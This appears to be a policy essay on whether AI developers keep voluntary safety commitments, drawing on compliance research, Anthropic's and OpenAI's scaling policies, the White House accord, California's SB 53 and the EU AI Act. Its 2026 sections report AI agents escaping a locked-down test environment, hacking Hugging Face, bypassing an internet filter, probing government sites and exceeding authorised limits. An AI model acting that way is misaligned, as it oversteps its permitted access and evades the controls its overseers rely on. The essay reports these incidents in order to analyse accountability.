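British ministers wrote climate plans and answered an independent committee every year under an Act that set no penalty for missing a carbon budget. Their compliance is a reason to think AI companies might also keep duties that courts cannot effectively enforce, but only if the companies share whatever made the ministers comply. The argument also assumes that public bodies reliably obey the law, which is doubtful.

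### How law restrains a government

*Law for States* (Goldsmith and Levinson, 2009) argues that law binding governments generally has no outside enforcer. Lawyers have long doubted international law because no world police force can enforce it. Goldsmith and Levinson reply that constitutional law has the same problem. A court can rule against a president, but it has no army and no control over spending, so the ruling works only if other officials obey it. James Madison, who helped draft the US Constitution, feared that written rights would be mere "parchment barriers" against a determined majority.

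Powerful people comply with constitutional rules partly because many of the rules forbid things they don't want to do anyway, much as Downs and colleagues said of treaties. But they also comply with some rules that stop them from doing what they want. Popular American presidents leave office after two terms, and populous states put up with small states having equal votes in the Senate.

Goldsmith and Levinson give several reasons why officials might accept such rules. A party in power may leave its opponents free to speak because it expects to be in opposition one day, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Officials may also tolerate a rule they dislike because reopening it could unsettle the whole system. Others come to think the rule is right, or see obeying it as part of their job.

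Duties like those in the Climate Change Act are statutory, and Goldsmith and Levinson treat statutes as an intermediate case. The source of the law is clearer, but there is still no power above the state to enforce it.

Some of these reasons apply to companies better than others. AI companies also deal with one another repeatedly, and their staff can come to see a rule as part of the job. But Madison's main remedy, giving rivals within government a motive to check each other, applies less well to commercial rivals. An opposition party can win votes by exposing a minister's breach, whereas an AI company might win more customers by copying a competitor's breach than by exposing it.

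Goldsmith and Levinson explain how a government could keep an unenforced duty, but they take no position on how well the mechanisms they describe work. They also accept that the threat of state sanctions is an important reason why people obey ordinary law, the kind that applies to companies. Their article therefore gives no reason to think that companies would behave as well without enforcement as with it.

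### Public facilities under the same laws

Konisky and Teodoro (2015), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, found that public bodies complied less well than private firms under the same rules. If officials had an unusually strong habit of obeying the law, the opposite should be true. The study covered compliance with the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011 at 3,102 American power plants (346 government-owned) and 1,009 hospitals (186 government-owned). It also covered compliance with the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013 at 4,277 water utilities serving at least 10,000 people each, about 89% of them government-owned. The results below adjust for differences such as size, past violations, state, and local poverty.

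| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones |
|---|---|
| Any clean air violation in a year | About 9% more likely |
| High-priority clean air violation in a year | About 20% more likely |
| Drinking water health violations | 14% more |
| Drinking water monitoring violations | 29% more |
| Sanction for a clean air violation | About 1% less likely (not statistically significant) |
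| Fine for a clean air violation | About 20% less likely |
| Formal action over a drinking water violation | 3 percentage points less likely (not statistically significant) |

Some of these gaps are small in absolute terms. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals broke clean air rules in a typical year, so a 9% increase is only about one percentage point. The clean air compliance gaps also stopped being statistically significant when Konisky and Teodoro included other kinds of facility. The evidence on penalties is weaker still, because only one of the three differences was statistically significant. Konisky and Teodoro still give the drinking water result some weight, because their data cover nearly every utility of that size. But complete data do not rule out chance as the reason for a gap between public and private owners.

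They attribute the difference to politics. A public water agency that needs better equipment has to persuade politicians to raise charges or find the money elsewhere, whereas a private utility can usually recover the cost through a legal process for setting prices. A public agency is also less likely to lose customers or investors over a violation. Fining a city takes money from the people the regulator is supposed to protect. Regulators can rarely close a public agency that breaks the rules; the EPA could not realistically shut down the US Navy, for example.

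Agencies also have political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal body that generates electricity, lost a series of court decisions over its Tellico Dam, and Congress then granted it an exemption.

The study did not test these motives directly. Governments may also end up running the facilities that are hardest to run well, and the data included only a rough measure of a water system's age. Still, any sense of duty these officials had was not enough to make their facilities comply better than private ones. Both laws carried penalties, so the study is only indirect evidence about duties that nobody enforces. An official might work harder to fulfil a duty that Parliament is watching than to meet a routine pollution limit.

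### Profit and competition

Companies have a stronger motive than agencies to break a duty, because a company's owners can keep the money saved, while an agency's managers usually can't. But Konisky and Teodoro cite research in which firms that broke environmental laws lost future sales and shareholder value, sometimes losing more than the penalty. Competition can therefore help enforce a duty if customers or investors notice a breach and care about it.

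Competition also makes enforcement more useful to the firms that want to comply. Konisky and Teodoro point out that a firm can pass the cost of a rule on to its customers fairly easily if its competitors must comply too. In the earlier example, safety tests cost a company $10 million and breaking its promise had an expected cost of $8.1 million, so it skipped the tests. Suppose effective enforcement makes every rival run the tests, and the company can then recover $3 million through higher prices. Complying now costs it a net $7 million, so it runs the tests even if its own expected penalty has not risen.

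If nobody enforces the duty, a company that complies alone may lose customers if it raises its prices to cover the cost. An agency with no competitors does not have this problem. The good record of some agencies under unenforced duties is therefore a poor guide to how a company would behave when its rivals are free to ignore the duty.

### Who pays a fine

When a regulator fines a city's water department, taxpayers or water customers usually pay, and the manager who caused the violation may lose nothing. When a regulator fines a company, the owners normally pay, and they can replace the managers. Fines should therefore deter companies more than agencies.

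However, one study found the reverse. The University of Kansas's *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ* summarises research by Earnhart and Jacobson on water pollution in six American states between 1997 and 2016. They compared 728 private facilities with 1,787 government ones, mostly municipal sewage works. Government facilities committed fewer violations after an enforcement action, but enforcement had no significant effect at private facilities.

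Fines may still affect private firms. The study measured how a facility behaved after regulators had punished it, so it would miss any firm that complied from the start because it feared a fine. The enforcement actions may also have been too small to matter to a profitable company. Embarrassment may matter more to a public manager, whose superiors answer to voters. Earnhart and Jacobson suggest that non-financial and institutional forces might explain why government facilities responded more strongly.

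Small fines may also backfire, as in the day-care study. *Certainty of Punishment* cites research in which explicit threats and coercive enforcement reduced compliance with environmental rules.

Firms may therefore respond less than agencies to an unenforced duty, but more to a fine that outweighs the profit from breaking it. The first claim is a reasonable inference from the pressures on firms and agencies, but the Kansas result is evidence against the second. A better test would follow public and private bodies under the same duty while a regulator suspended enforcement and later restored it with larger fines.

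### Oversight and disclosure

A minister can dismiss the head of an agency, auditors can examine its accounts, and a legislature can question its officials or cut its budget. This oversight can partly replace enforcement by a court. A company has a board, auditors and shareholders, but they mainly protect the company and its owners. Even the directors of a public benefit corporation, who must also consider other people's interests, answer only to shareholders in court.

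Political oversight works only when the overseers want the agency to keep its duty. In the Tellico case, Congress instead exempted the dam from the Endangered Species Act.

Public bodies also often have to disclose more than companies do. A journalist can use freedom of information law to ask a government department for its records, but usually has no such right to a company's test results. This makes it easier to detect when an agency breaks a commitment, provided the records exist and are accurate.

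The evidence is mixed on whether public agencies or private firms disclose problems better. Fu, Liu and Swallow's *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership* covers 317,587 American water systems from 1988 to 2017. Public systems had more health-related violations than private ones, but about 0.09 fewer monitoring and reporting violations per system per year. This seems to contradict Konisky and Teodoro, who found more monitoring violations at public utilities.

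System size may explain the disagreement. Konisky and Teodoro left out systems serving fewer than 10,000 people, whereas most of those in the later study were small, and some belonged to restaurants or petrol stations. Among systems serving more than 50,000 people, Fu and colleagues' estimates imply that public ones had about 0.14 more monitoring and reporting violations a year than private ones, but their database included only 184 private systems that large.

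Fu and colleagues suggest that some owners of private water systems skip tests on purpose. Taking a water sample is cheap, but a bad result can force the owner to replace pipes or build a treatment plant. Regulators also tend to punish a missed test less severely than contaminated water. The official records contained many cases in which a private system's owner missed a sample and never submitted it later, although this alone doesn't prove that the owner was hiding something.

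An AI developer could face a similar choice. If a test might show that a model is too dangerous to release, the developer may find it easiest to run a weaker test or none. Requiring developers to disclose results does little good without also specifying which tests they must run and when.

### Who can change the rule

Unlike an agency, which cannot repeal its own statute, a company can rewrite its own policy overnight, and AI companies have revised theirs. Goldsmith and Levinson quote the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who argued that a ruler who can repeal a law whenever he likes was never bound by it. By that reasoning, a policy binds a company only to the extent that changing it would hurt the company. A change could do so if the company had to announce it in advance and explain it to angry customers and staff.

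A government with a majority in Parliament has the same freedom, as with the child poverty target. A company whose policy becomes law can still lobby for an exemption, but Konisky and Teodoro expect agencies to win such appeals more often than firms do. In this respect, a statutory duty could restrain a company more than an agency, unless the company is so important to the government that it gets similar treatment.

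### Why AI companies might be different

The best defence of the analogy is that AI developers differ from ordinary companies in ways that could put them under pressure similar to that on a public agency. Many of their staff care about safety for its own sake, journalists and researchers watch them closely, and governments buy their products.

Staff can have this effect only if those who care about a commitment find out about a breach before it happens and can stop it or make it damaging to the company. They must also be willing to do so even when they own shares that would rise in value after a release. A resignation after the release shows that someone cared, but not that the company behaved differently. Better evidence would be internal records showing that staff objections delayed a product or changed a decision executives had already made. Researchers could also compare commitments that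 most staff can monitor with ones that only a few executives know about.

Public scrutiny deters a company from breaking a commitment only if outsiders can see the breach and the company loses something when they do. Researchers could check whether a company loses more customers, recruits or investors than its rivals in the period after a publicised breach. If it doesn't, scrutiny probably adds little to the penalty for breaking a promise.

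A government customer would have to be willing to stop buying after a breach, which is difficult if no other supplier is as good. A government that writes the commitment into its contract may be able to enforce it. Compliance would then be evidence that enforcement works, not that companies keep unenforceable promises.

Enforcement could also be weaker when the government is a customer. Konisky and Teodoro argue that regulators find it hard to punish agencies whose services they need, and the same could apply to an AI company that supplies the army or the tax authority. Researchers could test this by comparing how regulators treat government suppliers and other developers after similar breaches, or by looking for a case in which a government gave up a product it wanted because the supplier had broken a safety commitment.

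Any of these pressures could also weaken as a company grows. Staff who joined for the mission may leave, and a government may come to depend on a product it was once only trying out. Researchers could follow one company over time to see whether it becomes less reliable about keeping burdensome commitments after such a change.

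## What AI companies did with their voluntary commitments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House that they would test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft and report publicly on what the models could do (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*). Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple in July 2024. The White House set no penalty for breaking the commitments and created no system for checking whether companies kept them.

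### Eight promises and 16 companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, checks all 16 signatories against the eight commitments. The commitments were too vague to score directly, so Wang and colleagues split them into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company got a 1 on an indicator if they found public evidence from the company that it had done what it promised, and otherwise a 0. Two of them separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team decided the rest.

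For example, the companies promised to empower their trust and safety teams, which deal with harmful uses of a product. A company earned the point if it publicly identified such a team and its documents showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act. Only Google and Inflection, of the 16 companies, earned it.

The average score was 52%, according to the study's abstract. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The commitments also differed a great deal from one another.

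| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Make AI-generated audio and images traceable | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information on risks with companies and governments | 53% |
| Attack their own models to find dangers (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
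| Protect model weights | 17% |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it. The paper reports that 11 companies scored zero on protecting them, but its detailed tables give one of the 11, Palantir, full marks. If the tables are right, ten companies scored zero and the average score is 23%.

Wang and colleagues scored each company only on what it had disclosed about itself by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. A company that published nothing therefore got a 0, whatever it had done. They thought this was fair because a company could raise its own score by publishing more, and because the public should be able to check promises made in public. But only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, so a company could have kept its promise to protect its model weights and still scored 0 on it for not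 disclosing how.

A zero is therefore better evidence of a broken promise for some commitments than for others. Eight companies scored zero on bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who report flaws. Those zeros are probably better evidence than the zeros for protecting weights. Companies have a good reason to keep quiet about security, since a detailed description could help a thief, but a bug bounty only works if people know about it.

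Some of the high scores are misleading too. Fourteen companies got full marks for making audio and images traceable, but many of them had no models that produce either. The eight that did averaged 84%. All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum on safety standards because they belonged to a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether members shared any information about risks there. Every company also got the point for reporting what its models could do, which it would want to advertise anyway.

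Companies graded themselves more generously. Salesforce counted its bug bounty as fulfilling a commitment, although it did not say that the bounty covered its AI systems. Players in Barrett and Dannenberg's climate game also graded their own conduct leniently.

The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, averaged 74%, and the other ten averaged 41%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. These comparisons largely overlap, because six of the first seven signatories are the Forum's six members. The seventh, Inflection, never joined the Forum and scored 37%. One company is limited evidence, but its score is consistent with the explanation Wang and colleagues favour, that the promises already suited the way most of the early signatories did business. The Forum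 may also have helped its members by publishing technical reports on how to meet such commitments.

The study measures disclosed compliance and cannot show whether the pledge changed anything, because it has no scores for the same companies before they signed or for similar companies that never signed. The automated part of the search also looked for anything a company had done since the start of 2023, six months before the first signatures. A company could therefore earn points for things it was already doing, much as members of the 33/50 programme could count pollution cuts made before they joined.

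The scores also come from a period when companies had some reason to expect binding rules. When the Biden administration announced the commitments, it said it was pursuing legislation, and the companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. The Trump administration later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but left the commitments in place. Scoring the same companies again would show whether they disclosed less after regulation became less likely, although other things have also changed since then.

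### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had promised to stop work on a model if its safeguards fell behind, which could hurt its business far more than reporting what the model can do. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each one required. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic could not keep up with its own safety procedures.

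Anthropic dropped this commitment in the third version of the policy, in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Several companies release models of similar ability within months of one another, so Anthropic may rarely have such a lead.

Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked, improve what had not, and make its decisions more transparent. The argument for dropping the pause was that if one company stops while others carry on, the dangerous models still get built and the company that stopped loses business and influence. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, in which a firm keeps its promise only while its rivals keep theirs. A company could make this argument whether it cared only about safety or only about revenue, so the argument is not evidence of which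 motive mattered more.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post that someone at Anthropic wrote in a personal capacity, defends the change by arguing that Anthropic could always revise the policy. It adds that the policy had always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post concedes that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", meaning that it could not later back out, and accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

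In the comments on the LessWrong copy of the post, a critic replied that Anthropic's own staff had created the impression. He said they had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment and that he should hold Anthropic accountable to it. If so, staff left out the exit in the written policy, and Anthropic may have won trust, and perhaps recruits, because of what they said.

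Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that Anthropic is giving up hard commitments and will instead release a model whenever it finds its own arguments for doing so reasonable. But he also reports Anthropic's claims that it built somewhat stronger safeguards under the old policy, and that the policy helped persuade OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act then wrote the idea of a framework into law. Most of this is Anthropic's account of its record, but it fits the earlier prediction that companies would keep the less demanding parts of a framework more reliably than a promise to stop.

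Anthropic's decision to drop the pledge in February 2026 suggests that it thought it might one day have to pause. If the company had been sure that it would never have to, it could have kept the pledge with no downside and avoided the criticism. It is not clear that a pause was due at the time, so Anthropic may not have dropped the pledge to escape one.

### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

OpenAI's written policy still included a promise to stop development, but people disagreed about whether the conditions for stopping had been met. The company's Preparedness Framework sets two levels of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical". Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, explains that a model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise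 and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified suitable safeguards and security standards.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped from a locked-down test environment. The models used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Nolan that the unreleased model appeared to meet the Critical criteria. The founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, agreed because the system had worked on its own over a weekend, tried several approaches and combined several unknown flaws.

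The Midas Project's founder also pointed out that OpenAI could disagree because the threshold's first definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI could argue that the models had not shown they could exploit the most severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker control of the core of an operating system. Under the second definition, OpenAI could dispute whether Hugging Face was well defended or whether the attack was really new.

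Nolan asked OpenAI whether the models had reached the Critical level. A spokesperson did not answer, but said the company was reviewing the incident and would publish a technical report. In February, critics had accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards that the framework required for another model, GPT-5.3-Codex. In both cases OpenAI had written the rule and was the only party with authority to interpret it.

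On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out a Critical rating for its upcoming model Astra, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. OpenAI gave Astra that rating on 1 September, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Selected customers began to get the model two days later, AFP reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*.

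This did not necessarily break the promise. As Nolan quotes it, the framework requires OpenAI to halt until it has "specified" the right safeguards and standards. Under a literal reading, OpenAI could end the halt by writing a document. Calvin reads the framework as requiring OpenAI to put the safeguards in place before development continues, which would take longer and cost more. The delays could differ greatly, and no outsider has the power to decide which reading applies.

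### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI did stop some work that summer. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of the deployment-focused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its latest models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

The framework may have prompted this decision, since OpenAI was considering a Critical rating for Astra at the time and the framework calls for a halt at that level. But OpenAI stopped only part of its training, and only after the public had seen its models break into another firm. It had strong reasons to stop even without a framework. An agent that escapes once might next attack a customer or OpenAI itself. A class-action lawsuit over the break-in also accuses OpenAI of violating a computer fraud law, as Duball reports in *White House,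 major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

The framework had not prevented the conditions that led to the break-in. According to a New York Times report cited by Duball and based partly on company emails, OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months earlier, and executives had pressed for faster testing. Some staff apparently objected in time, but with little effect until after the incident.

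Anthropic is a useful comparison because six months earlier it had dropped its promise to pause. In July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. At the end of August, Anthropic said in a post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

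Both companies stopped some training within weeks of disclosing a break-in, although one still had a written promise to halt and the other had withdrawn its promise. This suggests that the incidents mattered more than the promises. The evidence is thin, since it covers only two companies, and Anthropic still had other safety commitments and staff who cared about them. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Duball reports that the company warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and another break-in would have made that warning harder to dismiss.

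An escaped agent can harm the company that built it, just as an accident can harm a chemical firm. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had a better record on accidents than on pollution, so the pauses are weak evidence of how AI companies would treat a danger that mainly harmed outsiders and took years to appear.

OpenAI paused again in September, this time more broadly, saying it would stop "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. News agencies gave different reasons. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, pointed to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got round a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*,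 linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. In both accounts, OpenAI was again reacting to something its agents had done.

Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests (summarised in Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). This is the best evidence for the view that AI companies will keep costly promises. In Seoul in 2024, OpenAI had promised not to deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below set thresholds, and it withheld this one because of tests that outsiders had not seen. The theory set out earlier predicted that companies would be unreliable about this kind of promise.

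OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold the model back, though. Businesses are unlikely to want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and another break-in could have cost OpenAI more than a late release. OpenAI could also still sell GPT-6 Astra, so it gave up only an improvement to an existing product. It was also under investigation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was examining several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

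The threat of new federal law probably influenced companies less than pressure from existing law and customers did. President Trump opposed AI legislation, and Duball describes Congress as at an impasse.

It would be stronger evidence if a company withheld a valuable model when no incident was in the news and no investigation was open.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of control, which are quoted in full in Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary*. The companies and the administration agreed on dates for these layers at a meeting on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

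| Layer | What each company promised | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and how they behave, and keep them from hacking | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
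| Board committee | Independent directors receive the reports and see that the company fixes problems | "Aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 |

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord imposes no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it. It also sets no qualifications for auditors and does not require companies to publish the findings. An auditor could report a serious breach to the board without the public ever hearing of it. Under the earlier decision rule, the audits would then do little to raise the chance that outsiders detect a breach, and the formal penalty would still be zero.

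Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that it left out the biggest risks. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them, but the accord does allow both practices.

Even a strict and independent auditor would check only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If its controls allow it to release a model after a weak test, and it runs that test, the controls have operated as intended. Responsible Care's outside audits had a similar weakness and no detectable effect on emissions. The dates agreed in December make this weakness harder to avoid, because the companies are due to hire their auditors a month before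 they must have minimum standards for the auditors to apply.

Some signatories may also have been doing part of this already. Five of the six had signed the 2023 commitments, and Wang and colleagues gave all five the point for letting outside experts test their models. Testing a model is different from auditing a company's controls, but a company could probably extend an existing contract and announce that it had complied. Microsoft's chief executive attended the September meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. If Microsoft hires a safety auditor at about the same time as the signatories, that would be a reason to doubt that the accord led them to hire theirs.

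The accord might have more influence through the laws or lawsuits that could follow it. According to its text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) says that a new federal task force will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Baker Botts adds that the group is considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. If the companies think a poor record would lead to a law or a lawsuit, they have a reason to keep the accord beyond anything in its text.

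By early December there was little sign that companies had hired the auditors. CNA's report of the meeting names no appointed auditor, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor describing the hiring deadline as one of the first official dates under a nonbinding agreement. A shared deadline could still help, as it probably did with British gender pay gap reports. But in that case a regulator wrote to late employers, and nobody is responsible for doing the same with AI companies that have no auditor by January.

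## How voluntary AI commitments become legally enforceable

A company can end up in court over a promise it made voluntarily, even though nobody can fine it for breaking the White House accord. A legislature can require companies to follow the safety policies they publish. An official can sue a company for misleading people about its precautions. Someone harmed by an AI system can use a published safety standard as evidence that the developer was careless.

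### Binding a company to its own policy

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to follow safety policies they write themselves. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The strictest requirements apply to "large" developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including revenue from affiliated companies.

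A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds the company uses to identify dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using its models internally. The company decides where to set each threshold and how strong each safeguard should be, but it must then comply with the framework it wrote.

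According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer can be penalized up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or submit a required document, fails to report a critical safety incident, makes a prohibited false or misleading statement, or fails to comply with its own framework. Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty. Employees can sue separately if the company retaliates against them for whistleblowing, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*.

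Legislators had considered a stronger law. Analyses from the California Legislature and the California State Assembly list the main changes to the bill, some of which addressed opponents' concerns.

| | Earlier version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Revenue of a "large" developer | Above $100 million | Above $500 million |
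| False or misleading statements | Prohibited | Prohibited unless made in good faith and reasonable |
| Risk assessments for internal use | Public | Confidential summary sent to the state |

In the earlier example, where one in ten breaches was fined, a $1 million fine added only $0.1 million to the expected cost of skipping safety tests. A $10 million fine would have raised that cost to only $9 million, still less than the $10 million the company saved.

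SB 53 could still affect the company's decision in other ways. A finding that the company broke the law would probably hurt its reputation more than a broken pledge would, and its lawyers might object to a release that breached its framework. A court could also find several violations in one release, for example if the company both breached its framework and misled the public about it.

Detection is a bigger weakness. The law's main system for informing the state about incidents requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, but losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a cyberattack counts if it amounts to a catastrophe. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. After OpenAI's agents autonomously broke into Hugging Face in July,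 the state said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold, as Pho reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

California may get better at finding breaches itself. In November 2025, Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). These staff could compare a company's framework with its published test results, even when the company has reported no incident.

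### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project compared OpenAI's conduct with its published safety framework. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI had published a safety report for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that the framework required safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them, Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026).

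OpenAI replied that the model had not triggered the requirement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that any model rated High for cybersecurity needed the safeguards before internal use. But OpenAI said it had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said it had no evidence GPT-5.3-Codex had the autonomy needed to escape or sabotage research.

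If the framework did require the safeguards, OpenAI probably did not meet the requirement. In its safety report, the company says that it monitored internal use only after the event, and that this monitoring would not be adequate for the formal report on safeguards against internal risks. OpenAI's defence therefore depends on its reading of the framework and its judgement that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

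The evidence on autonomy was mixed. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for autonomy and relied on substitutes. US government testers saw the model keep making progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours, and OpenAI's own simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, an outside test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

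OpenAI also treated uncertainty about the two abilities differently. It rated the model High for hacking because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level, but for autonomy it relied on the lack of evidence that the model had enough to require the safeguards. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it might have decided that the safeguards applied even under its narrower reading.

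Nathan Calvin of Encode said on X that the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if the framework was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. SB 53 would have let OpenAI amend its framework first, if it published any material change and a justification within 30 days.

Before SB 53, OpenAI had the final say on what its framework meant. Now a judge could decide, and OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading might not protect it. The law excuses misleading statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no similar exception for failing to comply with a framework. However, a judge can rule only if the attorney general sues. Unless that happens, OpenAI's interpretation stands, and outsiders are in much the same position as before. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law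 but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### Audits in Illinois and fines in Europe

*Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares California's law with similar laws passed by New York and Illinois. The Illinois law requires audits of the kind California dropped. An auditor with access to internal records might find breaches that a watchdog reading published reports would miss. But an audit against a company's own framework can only be as demanding as that framework, as with Responsible Care's certification.

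The EU's AI Act puts duties directly on developers of the most capable models, so a company cannot escape them by writing a weaker policy. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must document how they evaluated these models and tested them against attacks, and the EU's AI Office can demand internal records. Developers can use their adherence to an approved voluntary code of practice as evidence that they comply with the law.

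Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models. Article 101 of the EU AI Act sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million. Even if one breach in ten led to a fine of that size, the expected fine for skipping $10 million of tests would be $60 million.

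The Commission may never impose the maximum fine, and it has not had the power to fine long enough to show how readily it will use it. Companies also have until August 2027 to bring some older models into compliance. But the Commission can impose large fines and use internal records to check what companies say about themselves, two powers that SB 53 mostly lacks.

### Suing over misleading assurances

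Deception law can apply to a safety promise even if no statute requires the company to keep it. A plaintiff has to identify a public statement and show that it did not match what the company was doing and was likely to mislead people. Claims about current practice are the easiest to test. If a company says it monitors every experiment but doesn't, the claim is false when made. A promise to pause development is harder to challenge, because the company may have meant it at the time and changed its mind later.

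On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. No court has ruled on the allegations, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

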